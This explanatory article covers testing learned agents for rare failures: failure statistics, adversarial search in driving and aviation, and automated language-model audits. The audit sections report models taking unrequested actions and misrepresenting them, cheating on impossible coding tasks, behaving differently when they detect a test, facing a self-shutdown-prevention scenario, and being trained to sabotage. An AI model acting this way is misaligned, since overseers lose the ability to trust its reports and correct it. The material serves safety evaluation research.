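# Reducing rare, heavy-tailed failures in learned agents: searching for failures, repairing them and detecting new situations

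## Rare failures, heavy tails and three ways to reduce them

A learned agent is a system that acts in an environment by following a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that comes from training rather than from a programmer. Examples include self-driving cars, robot controllers and language models that carry out software tasks. Many learned agents work almost all the time and do most of their harm in a few unusual situations, which ordinary testing seldom produces. Researchers try to reduce that harm in three ways. They search for these situations before the agent is put into use, change the agent so that it can handle them and similar ones, and equip it to detect new situations. The work draws on reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward), the statistics of rare events and vehicle safety engineering.

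### Failures and failure rates

A failure is an outcome that the tester defined as unacceptable before the run began, where a run may be a task, an episode in a simulator or a mile of road. The failure rate is the probability that a run ends in failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) formalizes this with an indicator c, which is 1 if a run from starting situation x ends in failure and 0 if it does not. The failure rate p is the average of c over the starting situations that the environment normally produces and over chance events during the run. In the paper's two test beds, a failure meant that a simulated racing car hit a wall or a simulated human body fell over.

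Real tasks rarely allow such a clean definition. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. Whether this is a failure depends on how much the car endangered other people and whether the specification forbids what it did. The paper scores safety on a continuous scale and counts any run below a chosen threshold as a failure. The failure rate changes with the threshold, so a rate means little without the definition of failure used to calculate it.

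The expected number of failures in deployment is the failure rate multiplied by the deployment scale, which is the number of runs in real use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this calculation to language models, but cautions that it assumes independent runs under fixed conditions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Failures can therefore appear in use that never appeared in testing, even if both draw on the same mix of queries. Often the mixes differ, and distribution shift (a difference between the situations met in use and those met in training) can cause further failures.

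### A tail of situations and a tail of losses

People use "heavy tail" for two different things, and the remedies differ.

Engineers of self-driving cars usually mean a tail of situations: a huge number of different situations, each so rare that the training data probably lack it, that together occur often enough to matter. The vehicle safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares such data to a record of a million lottery tickets, which is unlikely to include a grand prize even though grand prizes exist and matter most. A rare situation can also consist entirely of ordinary objects. For example, a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign and a road worker holding up a portable one both involve a person, a pole and a sign. The car should drive on after the pedestrian has crossed, but it should wait for the worker to turn the sign. *"Curse of rarity"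 for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the problem to the combination of rare dangerous events and environments in which a great many things can vary at once.

Some invented numbers show why this tail is so stubborn. Suppose there are a million kinds of troublesome situation, and that a car meets each of them once in a billion miles. It then meets one or another of them about every 1,000 miles. Ten million miles of testing will bring about 10,000 such meetings, nearly all with different kinds, so the test covers about 1% of the tail. If the engineers fix every one of those perfectly, and the fixes help with nothing else, the car will go on meeting unfixed kinds every 1,010 miles or so. (Real tails are kinder than this in one respect. As *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out, a rare case is not always a difficult one, even for a system that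 never saw it in training.)

A tail of losses describes how bad a failure is once it happens. The textbook section *Tail Events and Black Swans* contrasts shark attacks with forest fires. A shark can hardly attack many people at once, so the total number of victims depends on all the attacks. Fire spreads from tree to tree, so the few largest fires may account for most of the forest lost.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives the exact mathematical definition of a heavy tail. Let P(X > x) be the chance that a loss X exceeds x. The distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x grows. This means the chance of a very large loss shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

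The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which P(X > x) = (m/x)^α. Here m is the smallest possible loss, and α, the shape, sets how fast the tail thins out. The share of the total that comes from the worst events follows in three steps:

- The worst fraction q of events are those with losses above m · q^(−1/α).
- The average loss above any threshold is α/(α − 1) times that threshold, and the average of all losses is α/(α − 1) times m.
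- The worst fraction q therefore makes up q^(1 − 1/α) of all loss.

With a shape of 1.2, the exponent is 1/6, and 0.01^(1/6) is about 0.46. The worst 1% of events therefore make up about 46% of all loss, and the worst one in a thousand make up about 32%. Under an exponential distribution, which has a light tail, the worst 1% make up under 6%. A Pareto distribution of shape 3 is also formally heavy-tailed, but its worst 1% make up less than 5% of the loss. For safety, it is therefore more useful to ask whether a few events make up much of the total loss than whether the distribution is formally heavy-tailed.

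If they do, even a tester who has collected many failures can badly misjudge the harm. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with shape 1.2, a random sample of 100 failures has a 37% chance of including none of the worst 1%. When that happens, the sample's average loss is, in expectation, a little over half the true average.

An agent can have either tail without the other. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, a simulated human body fell very rarely, and every fall counted the same. A trading program might lose small sums every day and a ruinous sum once in ten years. Both tails affect the expected harm per run, which is the sum, over all situations, of how often the situation occurs times how likely the agent is to fail in it times how much harm such a failure does. A situation that almost never occurs can still contribute a lot to this sum.

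### What a clean test record can show

Suppose an agent completes n independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, so it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

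| Clean test runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in 10 million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 300 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million thus takes about three million runs without a failure. An agent with a rate of exactly one in a million will still fail about ten times in ten million tasks. If one run fails during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 4.7 million runs to support the same claim.

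Uesato and colleagues met this problem in practice. A typical version of their simulated body fell once in about 110,000 episodes, so random testing needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of showing a single fall, which was more than the agent's training had taken. They also used random testing to try to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the agent, but 36 of them never failed, so the test could not show which of these was best. (An appendix to the paper gives the chance of seeing no failure in 2/p runs, where p is the probability of failure per run, as more than 50%. The correct figure is e⁻², about 14%.)

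Developers of language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model before releasing it. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not show up in a simulation of one million. By the formula above, the chance that it does is about 10%. They set a detectable-incidence threshold of about 0.003% for new kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic, which is also the upper bound that the rule of three gives after 100,000 conversations without a failure. A behaviour just under that threshold would occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

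All of this assumes that the agent tested is the agent in use, but developers change their agents often. Koopman (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update, which may come weekly, could invalidate earlier driving experience, as could every change in the surroundings. Many things can also change in a language model system. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) includes the weights, system prompt, retrieval, filters and request routing, among other things, in the configuration to which the evidence applies. Suppose a fleet completes a million runs a week and is updated every Monday. If each update invalidates the old evidence, no version ever collects more than a million failure-free runs, and the bound stays at three in a million however many years the fleet operates.

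Discarding all the old evidence after an update is too strict, since most updates leave most behaviour unchanged. A Bayesian analysis can carry some of that evidence forward as a prior, a starting estimate that new runs then revise. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that prior information is especially valuable when the count of events is zero, and that relying on upper bounds for the sake of caution may backfire. For example, a developer who compares versions by the upper bounds on their failure rates will keep an old agent with ten million clean runs over a new one with a hundred thousand, even if there are good reasons to think the new one is safer. But someone must judge how much of the old evidence still applies after a given update, and rare failures provide the least information for making that judgment.

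### Searching, repairing and detecting

When random runs cannot reach the tail, testers can use failure search, which means deliberately seeking situations in which the agent fails. They may use a failure predictor, a model that estimates from the starting situation how likely the agent is to fail, and concentrate their limited test runs where the estimate is high. Search is most useful for situations that rarely occur but nearly always end in failure, because random testing would use almost every run on other situations. Testers can also estimate the true failure rate with importance sampling, by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur and reweighting the results to correct for this. Search covers only situations that somebody can generate in a simulator, on a test track or as text. It reduces risk only if developers use the results to repair the agent or decide not to release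 it.

A repair is any change to the agent, such as retraining, new data or a hand-written rule, that is meant to stop a failure already found. Its value depends mostly on its transfer, the degree to which it also prevents similar failures. In the invented example of a million kinds of situation, 10,000 repairs without any transfer removed 1% of the tail. If each had covered fifty kinds, with no overlap, they would have removed half. Some repairs do transfer broadly. When Uesato and colleagues trained their driving agent on tracks with sharper turns than it would face, its failure rate fell roughly twenty-fold. However, they had chosen the harder tracks by hand, in a simulator where only the shape of the track varied. Koopman warns that on real roads, retraining on an edge case sometimes does not fix even that case. Repair can therefore remove only the risk from failures that search or experience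 has found, and from whichever similar failures the repair also prevents.

Novelty detectors address the situations that nobody generated and no repair covers. A detector scores how much the present situation differs from the training situations, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The agent then switches to a fallback, which may be to stop, slow down, hand over control or ask a person. The detector's miss rate is the share of new situations that raise no alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary situations that do. If the detector reports probabilities, they also need to be calibrated, meaning that they match how often the predicted events actually happen. Koopman regards deciding when to ask for help as a huge technical challenge, because learned systems tend to be overconfident in situations they have not seen.

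Detection can reduce harm in situations nobody foresaw, which search and repair can't be relied on to do. But it helps only when the detector catches the situation and the fallback then prevents the failure. If the detector catches 90% of the dangerous new situations and the fallback prevents 80% of the failures in them, together they remove 72% of the risk from new situations. They do nothing about familiar-looking situations that the agent handles badly. A fallback can also cause harm. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that in language-model agents, interventions guided by critic models that predicted failure accurately lowered performance by up to 26 percentage points in unfavourable conditions.

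### Where the ideas come from

The oldest source of these methods is rare-event simulation. Engineers who study queues, call centres and communication networks have long estimated the chance of a rare breakdown by simulating a version of the system in which breakdowns are common, then correcting the estimate for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this method to harmful answers, using altered copies of a model that produce them more often.

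Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, brought the approach to learned agents. Their examples were a gust of wind that rolls a robot over, a failed link in a computer network and a sudden market upheaval. In their model, each step of a simulation has a small probability of being a rare event and otherwise follows the normal dynamics. The learner estimates how well a given policy will do in the long run. Rare events would occur too seldom at their natural rate for an accurate estimate, so the simulator raises their probability and the algorithm corrects for the change. The algorithm also adjusts the raised probability during learning, so that rare events occur in proportion to their effect on the estimate. Their definition of a rare event excludes unlikely events that make no difference to the outcome.

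To use this approach, the experimenter must know what the rare event is and how often it truly occurs. The event must also occur independently of what the agent does, so the approach suits gusts of wind better than crashes caused by the agent's own driving. Later work has reduced the need for special sampling in some cases. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* proves that, for systems with finitely many states, temporal difference learning can predict rare events far more efficiently than plain averaging over runs. This standard method builds each state's estimate from the estimates of the states that follow it.

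The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a scheme that lets an agent learn from catastrophes before deployment without hurting anyone. It builds on bandit learning, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and observes the reward. In Taylor's scheme, each arm is a candidate policy. During an exploration phase, the learner may deliberately pick catastrophic arms and observe the consequences. This is safe because the catastrophes happen only in simulation or because human overseers only evaluate the proposed actions. The learner must then choose one arm for deployment that almost never causes a catastrophe.

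Suppose the tolerable risk is τ, so each catastrophe carries a penalty of 1/τ in units where ordinary rewards run up to b. A standard bandit algorithm needs a number of trials that grows with (b + 1/τ)², because a rare, large penalty makes the average payoff hard to estimate. Taylor's scheme gives the learner a guess about which situations lead to catastrophe. The learner draws its risky situations from that guess and caps the penalty. The number of trials then grows with (b + a(ε + b))², which does not depend on τ. Here ε is the shortfall in payoff that the designer will accept, and a measures how far off the guess may be. The guess must give every catastrophic situation at least 1/a of the probability it has among a policy's actual catastrophes. With b = 1, ε = 0.1, a = 10 and τ = 1/1,000, the first expression is about 7,000 times the second. This ratio probably overstates the scheme's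 advantage, because the rule of three suggests that a better standard method would need trials in proportion to 1/τ rather than 1/τ².

The saving depends on the guess, which must cover the catastrophes of every candidate policy, including failures that only one policy would produce. At least one candidate must cause no catastrophes, and the designers must know the mix of situations that the agent will meet in use. The exploration phase must also actually be harmless, which it is not if the agent can act outside the simulation.

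## Searching for situations in which the agent fails

A failure search usually goes through six steps. Take an invented warehouse robot that must not hit people:

1. The tester defines the failure before any run, for example as contact with a person at more than half a metre per second. A graded measure, such as the smallest distance between robot and person, helps too, because it separates a near miss from an uneventful run.
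2. The tester describes the space of situations: what can vary (the number of people, their paths, the lighting, the load) and, if possible, how likely each value is.
3. The tester chooses a method for picking situations from that space.
4. The agent runs in a simulator or in a sandbox, a closed-off computer system in which its actions have no outside effects.
5. The tester sorts the failures into kinds, so that ten collisions with the same cause count as one problem.
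6. The tester decides when to stop.

Most research concerns the choice of method, and good methods are hundreds or thousands of times faster than random testing.

### Random tests and expert lists

Random testing samples situations at the frequencies expected in use. It does not require knowing where the failures are, and its results give a direct estimate of the failure rate. However, it is very slow when failures are rare.

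Experts can instead write down the situations that worry them. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes how engineers test automated vehicles in representative and safety-critical traffic situations instead of relying on total mileage alone. Shared collections such as CommonRoad let different teams test motion planning on the same problems. An expert list is easy to rerun after every update and can preserve the lessons of past accidents, but it contains only what its authors thought of. For language models, the list would also have to be enormous. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that their possible behaviours are far too numerous and complex for researchers to test by hand.

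### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, a second learner controls the parts of the environment normally left to chance, such as wind or the behaviour of other drivers. It earns rewards for making the agent fail through a likely series of events. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US aviation authority was developing ACAS X to replace TCAS.

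The second learner's reward has three parts:

- At each step before the end, it receives log p(x | s), where x is the disturbance it chose and p(x | s) is the probability of that disturbance in the current state s.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without one, it loses d, the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from a failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the most likely one gets the highest reward. Suppose one collision requires three independent gusts of wind, each with a probability of 1 in 100, and another requires a single gust with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The first reduces the learner's reward by 13.8 points and the second by 9.2, so the learner favors the second, which is a hundred times more likely. The miss distance guides the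 learner before it has found any failures.

For ACAS X, a failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The learner controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following the system's advice. Because the researchers had the collision-avoidance software only as a compiled program, the learner could not read its internal state and instead chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator. A list of seeds reproduces an encounter exactly, so the learner could return to a promising moment and try a different continuation. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more runs on branches that have produced high rewards so far but gives a bonus to those it has seldom tried.

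Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with starting positions drawn from a statistical model of US radar data, and found near collisions in 18. They also found near collisions in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling with the same computing time found none. The 18% is not an estimate of how often ACAS X fails, because the learner was steering the pilots towards collisions. The other 82 encounters are not necessarily safe, because the search may have missed a near collision.

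The most important failure the search found involved three aircraft. Aircraft coordinate in pairs to decide which will climb and which will descend, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. Each then got the same instruction, so none gained vertical distance from the others. The ACAS X developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it. The search found it without any information about the design, which is good evidence that the method finds real defects, but not evidence that it finds defects experts would miss.

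Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the learner when one failed and the other did not. They kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starting positions. They found 28 runs with a near collision only under ACAS X and 39 with one only under TCAS. Some of the 28 occurred because ACAS X warns later than TCAS to avoid needless alerts, which sometimes leaves too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending steeply. Developers can use the same method to look for failures that an update introduced, with the old version as the baseline.

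### A failure predictor trained on weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues considered a harder case, in which the tester learns only whether a run failed, not how close it came to failing. Their simulated humanoid fell too rarely to provide enough examples to learn from, so they used data from earlier versions of the agent, which had failed much more often during training.

For each training episode, they recorded the starting situation, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the training procedure had added to the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed. They discarded the earliest episodes, in which the agent failed very often, and trained a neural network on the rest to estimate f(x), the probability that the agent fails when it starts in situation x. To search for failures, they drew n starting situations at random, ran the agent only on the one with the highest f(x),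 and repeated this with new draws until the agent failed. Estimating f(x) takes very little computation compared with running the agent. They set n to 1,000 for the driving agent and 10,000 for the humanoid.

The table compares this method with random testing and with replay, which reruns the starting situations that led to failures in training. It shows the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure. Each entry is the median of five separately trained agents, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

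| Method | Simulated driving | Simulated humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Replay of training failures | found none | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
| Failure predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
| Speed-up of predictor over random testing | 198 (65–250) | 3,100 (2,100–3,800) |

The reduction in time is smaller because the predictor needs training. Including training time, the search was 27 times faster than random testing for the driving agent and 61 times faster for the humanoid, where random testing took about 77 hours to find a fall.

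The speed-up also depends on n. The best of n random candidates can't fail more than n times as often as an average one, so no predictor could have achieved a speed-up of more than 1,000 times in driving or 10,000 times on the humanoid. The actual predictors reached about a fifth of that limit in driving and a third on the humanoid. When Uesato and colleagues scored ten times as many candidates, the median fell to 3 episodes in driving and 11 on the humanoid.

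This works only if weak and strong versions of the agent fail in similar situations. Uesato and colleagues explain why with a simplified case. Suppose the probability of failure is g(x) · h(θ), where g(x) measures how difficult the situation is and h(θ) how failure-prone version θ of the agent is. An early version that fails 1,000 times as often as the final one supplies 1,000 times as many failures from which to learn g. Even if the predictor gets h badly wrong for the final version, it still ranks the situations correctly, because h multiplies every situation's score by the same amount.

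The method breaks down when training changes which situations are difficult. For example, early versions of a driving agent might crash on sharp bends, and training might fix this but leave a rare fault on long, fast straights. The predictor would then select sharp bends for nearly every test run. The search would do worse than random testing, and the tester might take its failure to find faults as a sign that the agent is safe.

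The replay results show that situations that made an agent fail earlier in training do not always make it fail later. One of the five humanoid agents had learned to handle every starting pose that had made it fall in training, yet it still fell from others. The predictor did well on the same agents, so the general pattern of difficulty had stayed similar. But this evidence comes from only two simulators and from versions of an agent within a single training run. As a precaution, a tester can spend half the runs on random testing. The search then takes at most twice as long as random testing alone.

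Another option is to learn the predictor from the current agent during the search. DNV, a company that assesses the safety of ships and other industrial systems, describes such an approach in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the outcome of an untried test and how uncertain that estimate is. After each run, DNV updates the model and uses it to choose the next test near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, where a result is likely to be most informative. This approach does not assume that different versions of the agent fail in similar ways, but the space of test conditions must be simple enough for a few runs to reveal the boundary. DNV's examples are a car braking behind another and a drone that must stay within a range of heights.

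### From trained traffic to generated worlds

The predictor chooses only how an episode begins, but danger in traffic often develops from what several drivers do over the following seconds. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained the surrounding cars to create that danger. The main obstacle was that nearly every moment of traffic is harmless, so the few dangerous moments get lost in the data. The method removes the harmless moments from the training data and joins the remaining ones together. Training then attributes a crash only to decisions that could have contributed to it.

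In one simulation, a network controlled the eight cars nearest to a self-driving car and earned 20 points for every crash. The network learned to cause crashes when the method deleted 99.3% of the time steps from its training data. An otherwise identical network trained on all the data made no progress.

Feng and colleagues then built a test environment in which traffic behaves naturally except at selected moments, when a car may make a dangerous manoeuvre. In a simulated highway test, crashes occurred in about 3 of every 1,000 runs, compared with 1.6 in 10 million under natural traffic, and reweighting the results recovered the natural rate. Without retraining, the same environment sped up testing of a second driving model roughly a thousandfold, which suggests that the two models had similar weaknesses. The team also tested a real car on two physical tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic.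 They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other to get estimates that would each have taken more than 20 million runs in natural traffic.

The trained traffic used the positions and speeds of vehicles. A search limited to these cannot find cases where an agent misreads a strange object or fails in heavy snow. Finding such failures requires a simulator that also produces what the car's sensors would record.

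The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator that does this, the Waymo World Model. It generates camera images and readings from lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive 3D scenes. Genie 3's training videos cover far more situations than Waymo's cars have encountered. Engineers can describe a scene in words, arrange the road and the other road users, or replay a recorded drive with a different manoeuvre. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, an elephant, and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex. The simulator can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a scene as the Waymo car's sensors would record it.

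Some earlier simulators reconstructed scenes from recorded drives, and their images broke down when the simulated car strayed too far from the recorded route. NVIDIA gives a similar reason for building OmniDreams, another generated driving world that responds to the car's actions.

These simulators can produce a much wider range of situations, but someone still has to decide which ones to generate. Waymo describes engineers choosing the scenes, which is closer to an expert list than to an automated search. Its announcement does not report how many failures the simulator has revealed or how closely the generated sensor data match real data.

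### Language models that test other models

A language model can write test situations for another language model, the target, and act them out. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that does this, in October 2025. An auditor model receives a seed instruction describing a scenario and the behaviour to probe. The auditor then plays the user and simulates the tools while the target responds. A judge model scores the resulting transcript for behaviours such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests.

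Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seed instructions with two different auditors, which gave 362 transcripts per target model, and three judges scored each one. For example, Grok 4 took actions that nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned, more often than any other model tested. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they do not estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, because they depend on how many of the seeds invite the behaviour.

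People still choose most of what Petri looks for. Anthropic recommends brainstorming widely, drawing on real incidents and other safety research, then drafting seeds and trying them on a few models. It suggests these can include older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. Testing on older models has the same weakness as Uesato and colleagues' predictor, because a developer who kept only the seeds that made those models misbehave would throw away any that expose a new kind of failure in a stronger model.

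Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) present *Bloom*, a narrower tool. A researcher specifies one behaviour, and Bloom generates many scenarios to measure how often and how severely it appears. They published results for four behaviours in 16 models. Petri's third version includes Bloom, so a tester can survey many behaviours with Petri and then examine a worrying one with Bloom. Anthropic has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the results do not depend on any AI developer.

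### Implausible and unavoidable failures

A learner rewarded only for causing failures can easily find unrealistic ones. In one crash that Feng and colleagues' network produced, three cars cooperated to encircle the self-driving car. The reward didn't discourage this, because every crash earned the same 20 points. Adaptive stress testing penalizes unlikely events, but the penalty is only as accurate as its probability model. For example, Lee and colleagues found some near collisions in which a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards a passing aircraft. They judged these cases even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots receive an early traffic alert that the simulator left out.

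Implausible failures are a problem because repairing them can worsen the agent's behaviour in ordinary situations. The designers of ACAS X could have made it intervene earlier in case a pilot made such a manoeuvre, but it would then have issued more alerts in ordinary flights.

Other failures found by the search are plausible but unavoidable. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the agent's lane at the last moment. Comparing two systems helps identify the avoidable failures. If TCAS avoids an aircraft collision that ACAS X does not, the collision was probably avoidable.

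Implausible scenarios cause another problem in tests of language models, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. Petri 2.0 therefore includes a classifier that flags unrealistic messages for the auditor to rewrite. Together, the classifier and more realistic seeds reduced how often Claude models voiced suspicion that they were being tested, by a median of 47.3%. But these changes also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models missed them. A lower rate of misbehaviour after such a change can therefore mean that the search has become worse at finding failures.

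In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured realism more directly. They showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri test and one from real use, and asked which was real. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would pick the test half the time. In tests of whether a coding model would cheat on an impossible task, the judge picked the test in 4.6% of pairs, and in 32.8% when the auditor could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The target model cheated about as often as before, so in this case the less realistic tests had not been misleading. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that giving an auditor a tool for writing convincing single prompts did not make its conversations more realistic, so better-written messages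 alone may not be enough.

Another approach is to run the target inside the software that surrounds it in real use. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* does this in a sandbox for coding agents such as Claude Code. The auditor cannot control the system prompt and tools, so it can create fewer kinds of situations, but they are closer to those the agent meets in real use.

Sometimes a test looks fake because of the scenario itself. Kissane and colleagues tested a scenario in which a model could prevent its own shutdown, and the judge hardly ever rated it as real, even with realistic surroundings. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15%, and adding the real material raised it only to 19.3%. When they asked the judge to compare real conversations, it tended to pick the harmful ones as the tests. Unusual real events can look fake, so testers who discard every find that looks strange will discard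 part of the tail they set out to search. They should instead ask whether the situation could occur, roughly how often, and how much harm a failure would do.

### Gaps between the simulator and the world

A simulator can produce failures that would not happen in reality and miss failures that would. The first error is easier to correct because a tester can rerun each failure in a more accurate simulator or on a test track, whereas a missed failure leaves nothing to rerun. In Lee and colleagues' simulator, for example, the sensors had no noise, and pilots always obeyed an instruction after a fixed delay of three or five seconds. Searching it could not have revealed a near collision caused by a faulty altitude reading or by a pilot who ignored the instructions throughout. DNV notes that any safety claim based on such tests depends on whether the simulator is accurate enough and the assumed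 mix of operating conditions is right.

The description of the search space can also leave out whole kinds of situation. Uesato and colleagues' driving agent drove alone on tracks whose shapes were described by 12-number vectors, so the search could find difficult bends but could not find failures involving other drivers. Feng and colleagues cite a model that divides driving scenarios into six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions such as weather, and digital information. Their own tests mainly varied the moving objects and the road geometry. A thousandfold speed-up within those two layers does not help find a failure that depends on a temporary road sign.

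Generated worlds and language-model auditors can produce far more variation than this, but they also lack a complete list of what might matter. New kinds of situation have to come from outside the search, for example from incidents in real use or from people with different experience. For this reason, Anthropic invites other researchers to contribute seeds.

### Counting kinds of failure and deciding when to stop

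The number of failures found is a poor measure of a search. Uesato and colleagues point out that the fastest way to find a failure is to run the agent repeatedly in the situation where it is most likely to fail. A search that did this could report thousands of failures with the same cause. Their 198-fold and 3,100-fold speed-ups are for finding the first failure, and the speed-up for finding every kind of failure might be much smaller.

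Duplicates can also distort comparisons. The 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed came from 10 starting positions, and the 39 in which only TCAS failed came from 22. TCAS thus looks about 40% worse by the number of runs but more than twice as bad by the number of starting positions.

Lee and colleagues manually sorted the failures they found, which was difficult because most near collisions had several contributing causes. One way to separate the causes is to rerun a failure with one element removed at a time, such as a turn or a steep descent, and note which removals prevent it. Failures prevented by the same removals probably belong in the same group.

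After sorting the failures by kind, the tester can estimate the chance that the next one is of a new kind. Suppose a search has produced 200 failures of 30 kinds, and 12 of those kinds have appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance of a new kind at about 12/200, or 6%. The tester can stop when this chance is too small to justify further runs. The estimate is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the search keeps sampling in the same way, and an adaptive search does not. It also excludes kinds of failure that the search can't reach.

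Testers can check what a search is able to find by planting a fault and seeing whether the search detects it. Gupta and colleagues report that Bloom reliably distinguishes ordinary models from models that researchers made to misbehave. Anthropic found that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. A model that hid its sabotage would be a harder test. If a search misses a planted fault, testers should put little trust in a clean result from it and improve the method before doing more runs.

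## Measuring failure rates too low to observe directly

A failure search shows in which situations an agent can fail, but not how often it will fail in use. A tester can measure this rate directly by running the agent in randomly drawn situations and counting the failures. With k failures, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√k of the rate, so a tester who wants a 10% standard error needs about 100 failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a policy for Go2, a four-legged robot, that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. Collecting 100 failures would take about 280,000 runs. At that rate, 50 trials on a physical robot would have less than a 2% chance of producing a failure. If the rate were one in 100,000, collecting 100 failures would take about ten million runs.

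Four methods can estimate the failure rate with far fewer runs. Each relies on some knowledge about the failures, and its estimate can be badly wrong if that knowledge is incomplete.

| Method | What the tester does | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Tests dangerous situations more often than they occur, then corrects for this | The tester knows roughly where all the important failures lie and how often those situations occur |
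| Splitting | Copies runs that are approaching a failure and continues each copy separately | Runs can be paused and copied, and some measure shows how close a run is to failing |
| Extrapolation | Measures the risk in a moderate number of cases and extends the trend | The cases come from the same mix as real use, and each gives a graded risk |
| Amplification | Makes the agent fail often, measures that rate and works back to the original agent | The tester has versions of the agent from before and after the training that made the failure rare |

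### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real use and q(x) the probability with which the tester chooses it. Statisticians call q the proposal. After n runs, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · cᵢ, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

and cᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it did not. If the tester chooses a situation 500 times as often as it occurs, each failure in it counts for 1/500.

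This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test is the true rate. If the agent fails in situation x with probability f(x), the average contribution of one run is the sum over all situations of q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x). The q(x) cancels, leaving the sum of p(x) · f(x), which is the failure rate. The cancellation works only if the tester has some chance of choosing every situation that can occur and lead to failure. If so, the choice of proposal affects only how widely the estimates scatter.

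Uesato and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x) · √f(x). The variance depends on the sum of p(x)² · f(x)/q(x), which this choice of q minimizes. If two situations are equally common and the agent fails in 1% of runs in one and 0.01% in the other, the tester should choose the riskier one ten times as often, although failure there is a hundred times as likely. The square root appears because the tester controls the starting situation but not the chance events during the run. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula with f(x) in place of its square root, which is optimal only if the agent either always or never fails in a given situation.

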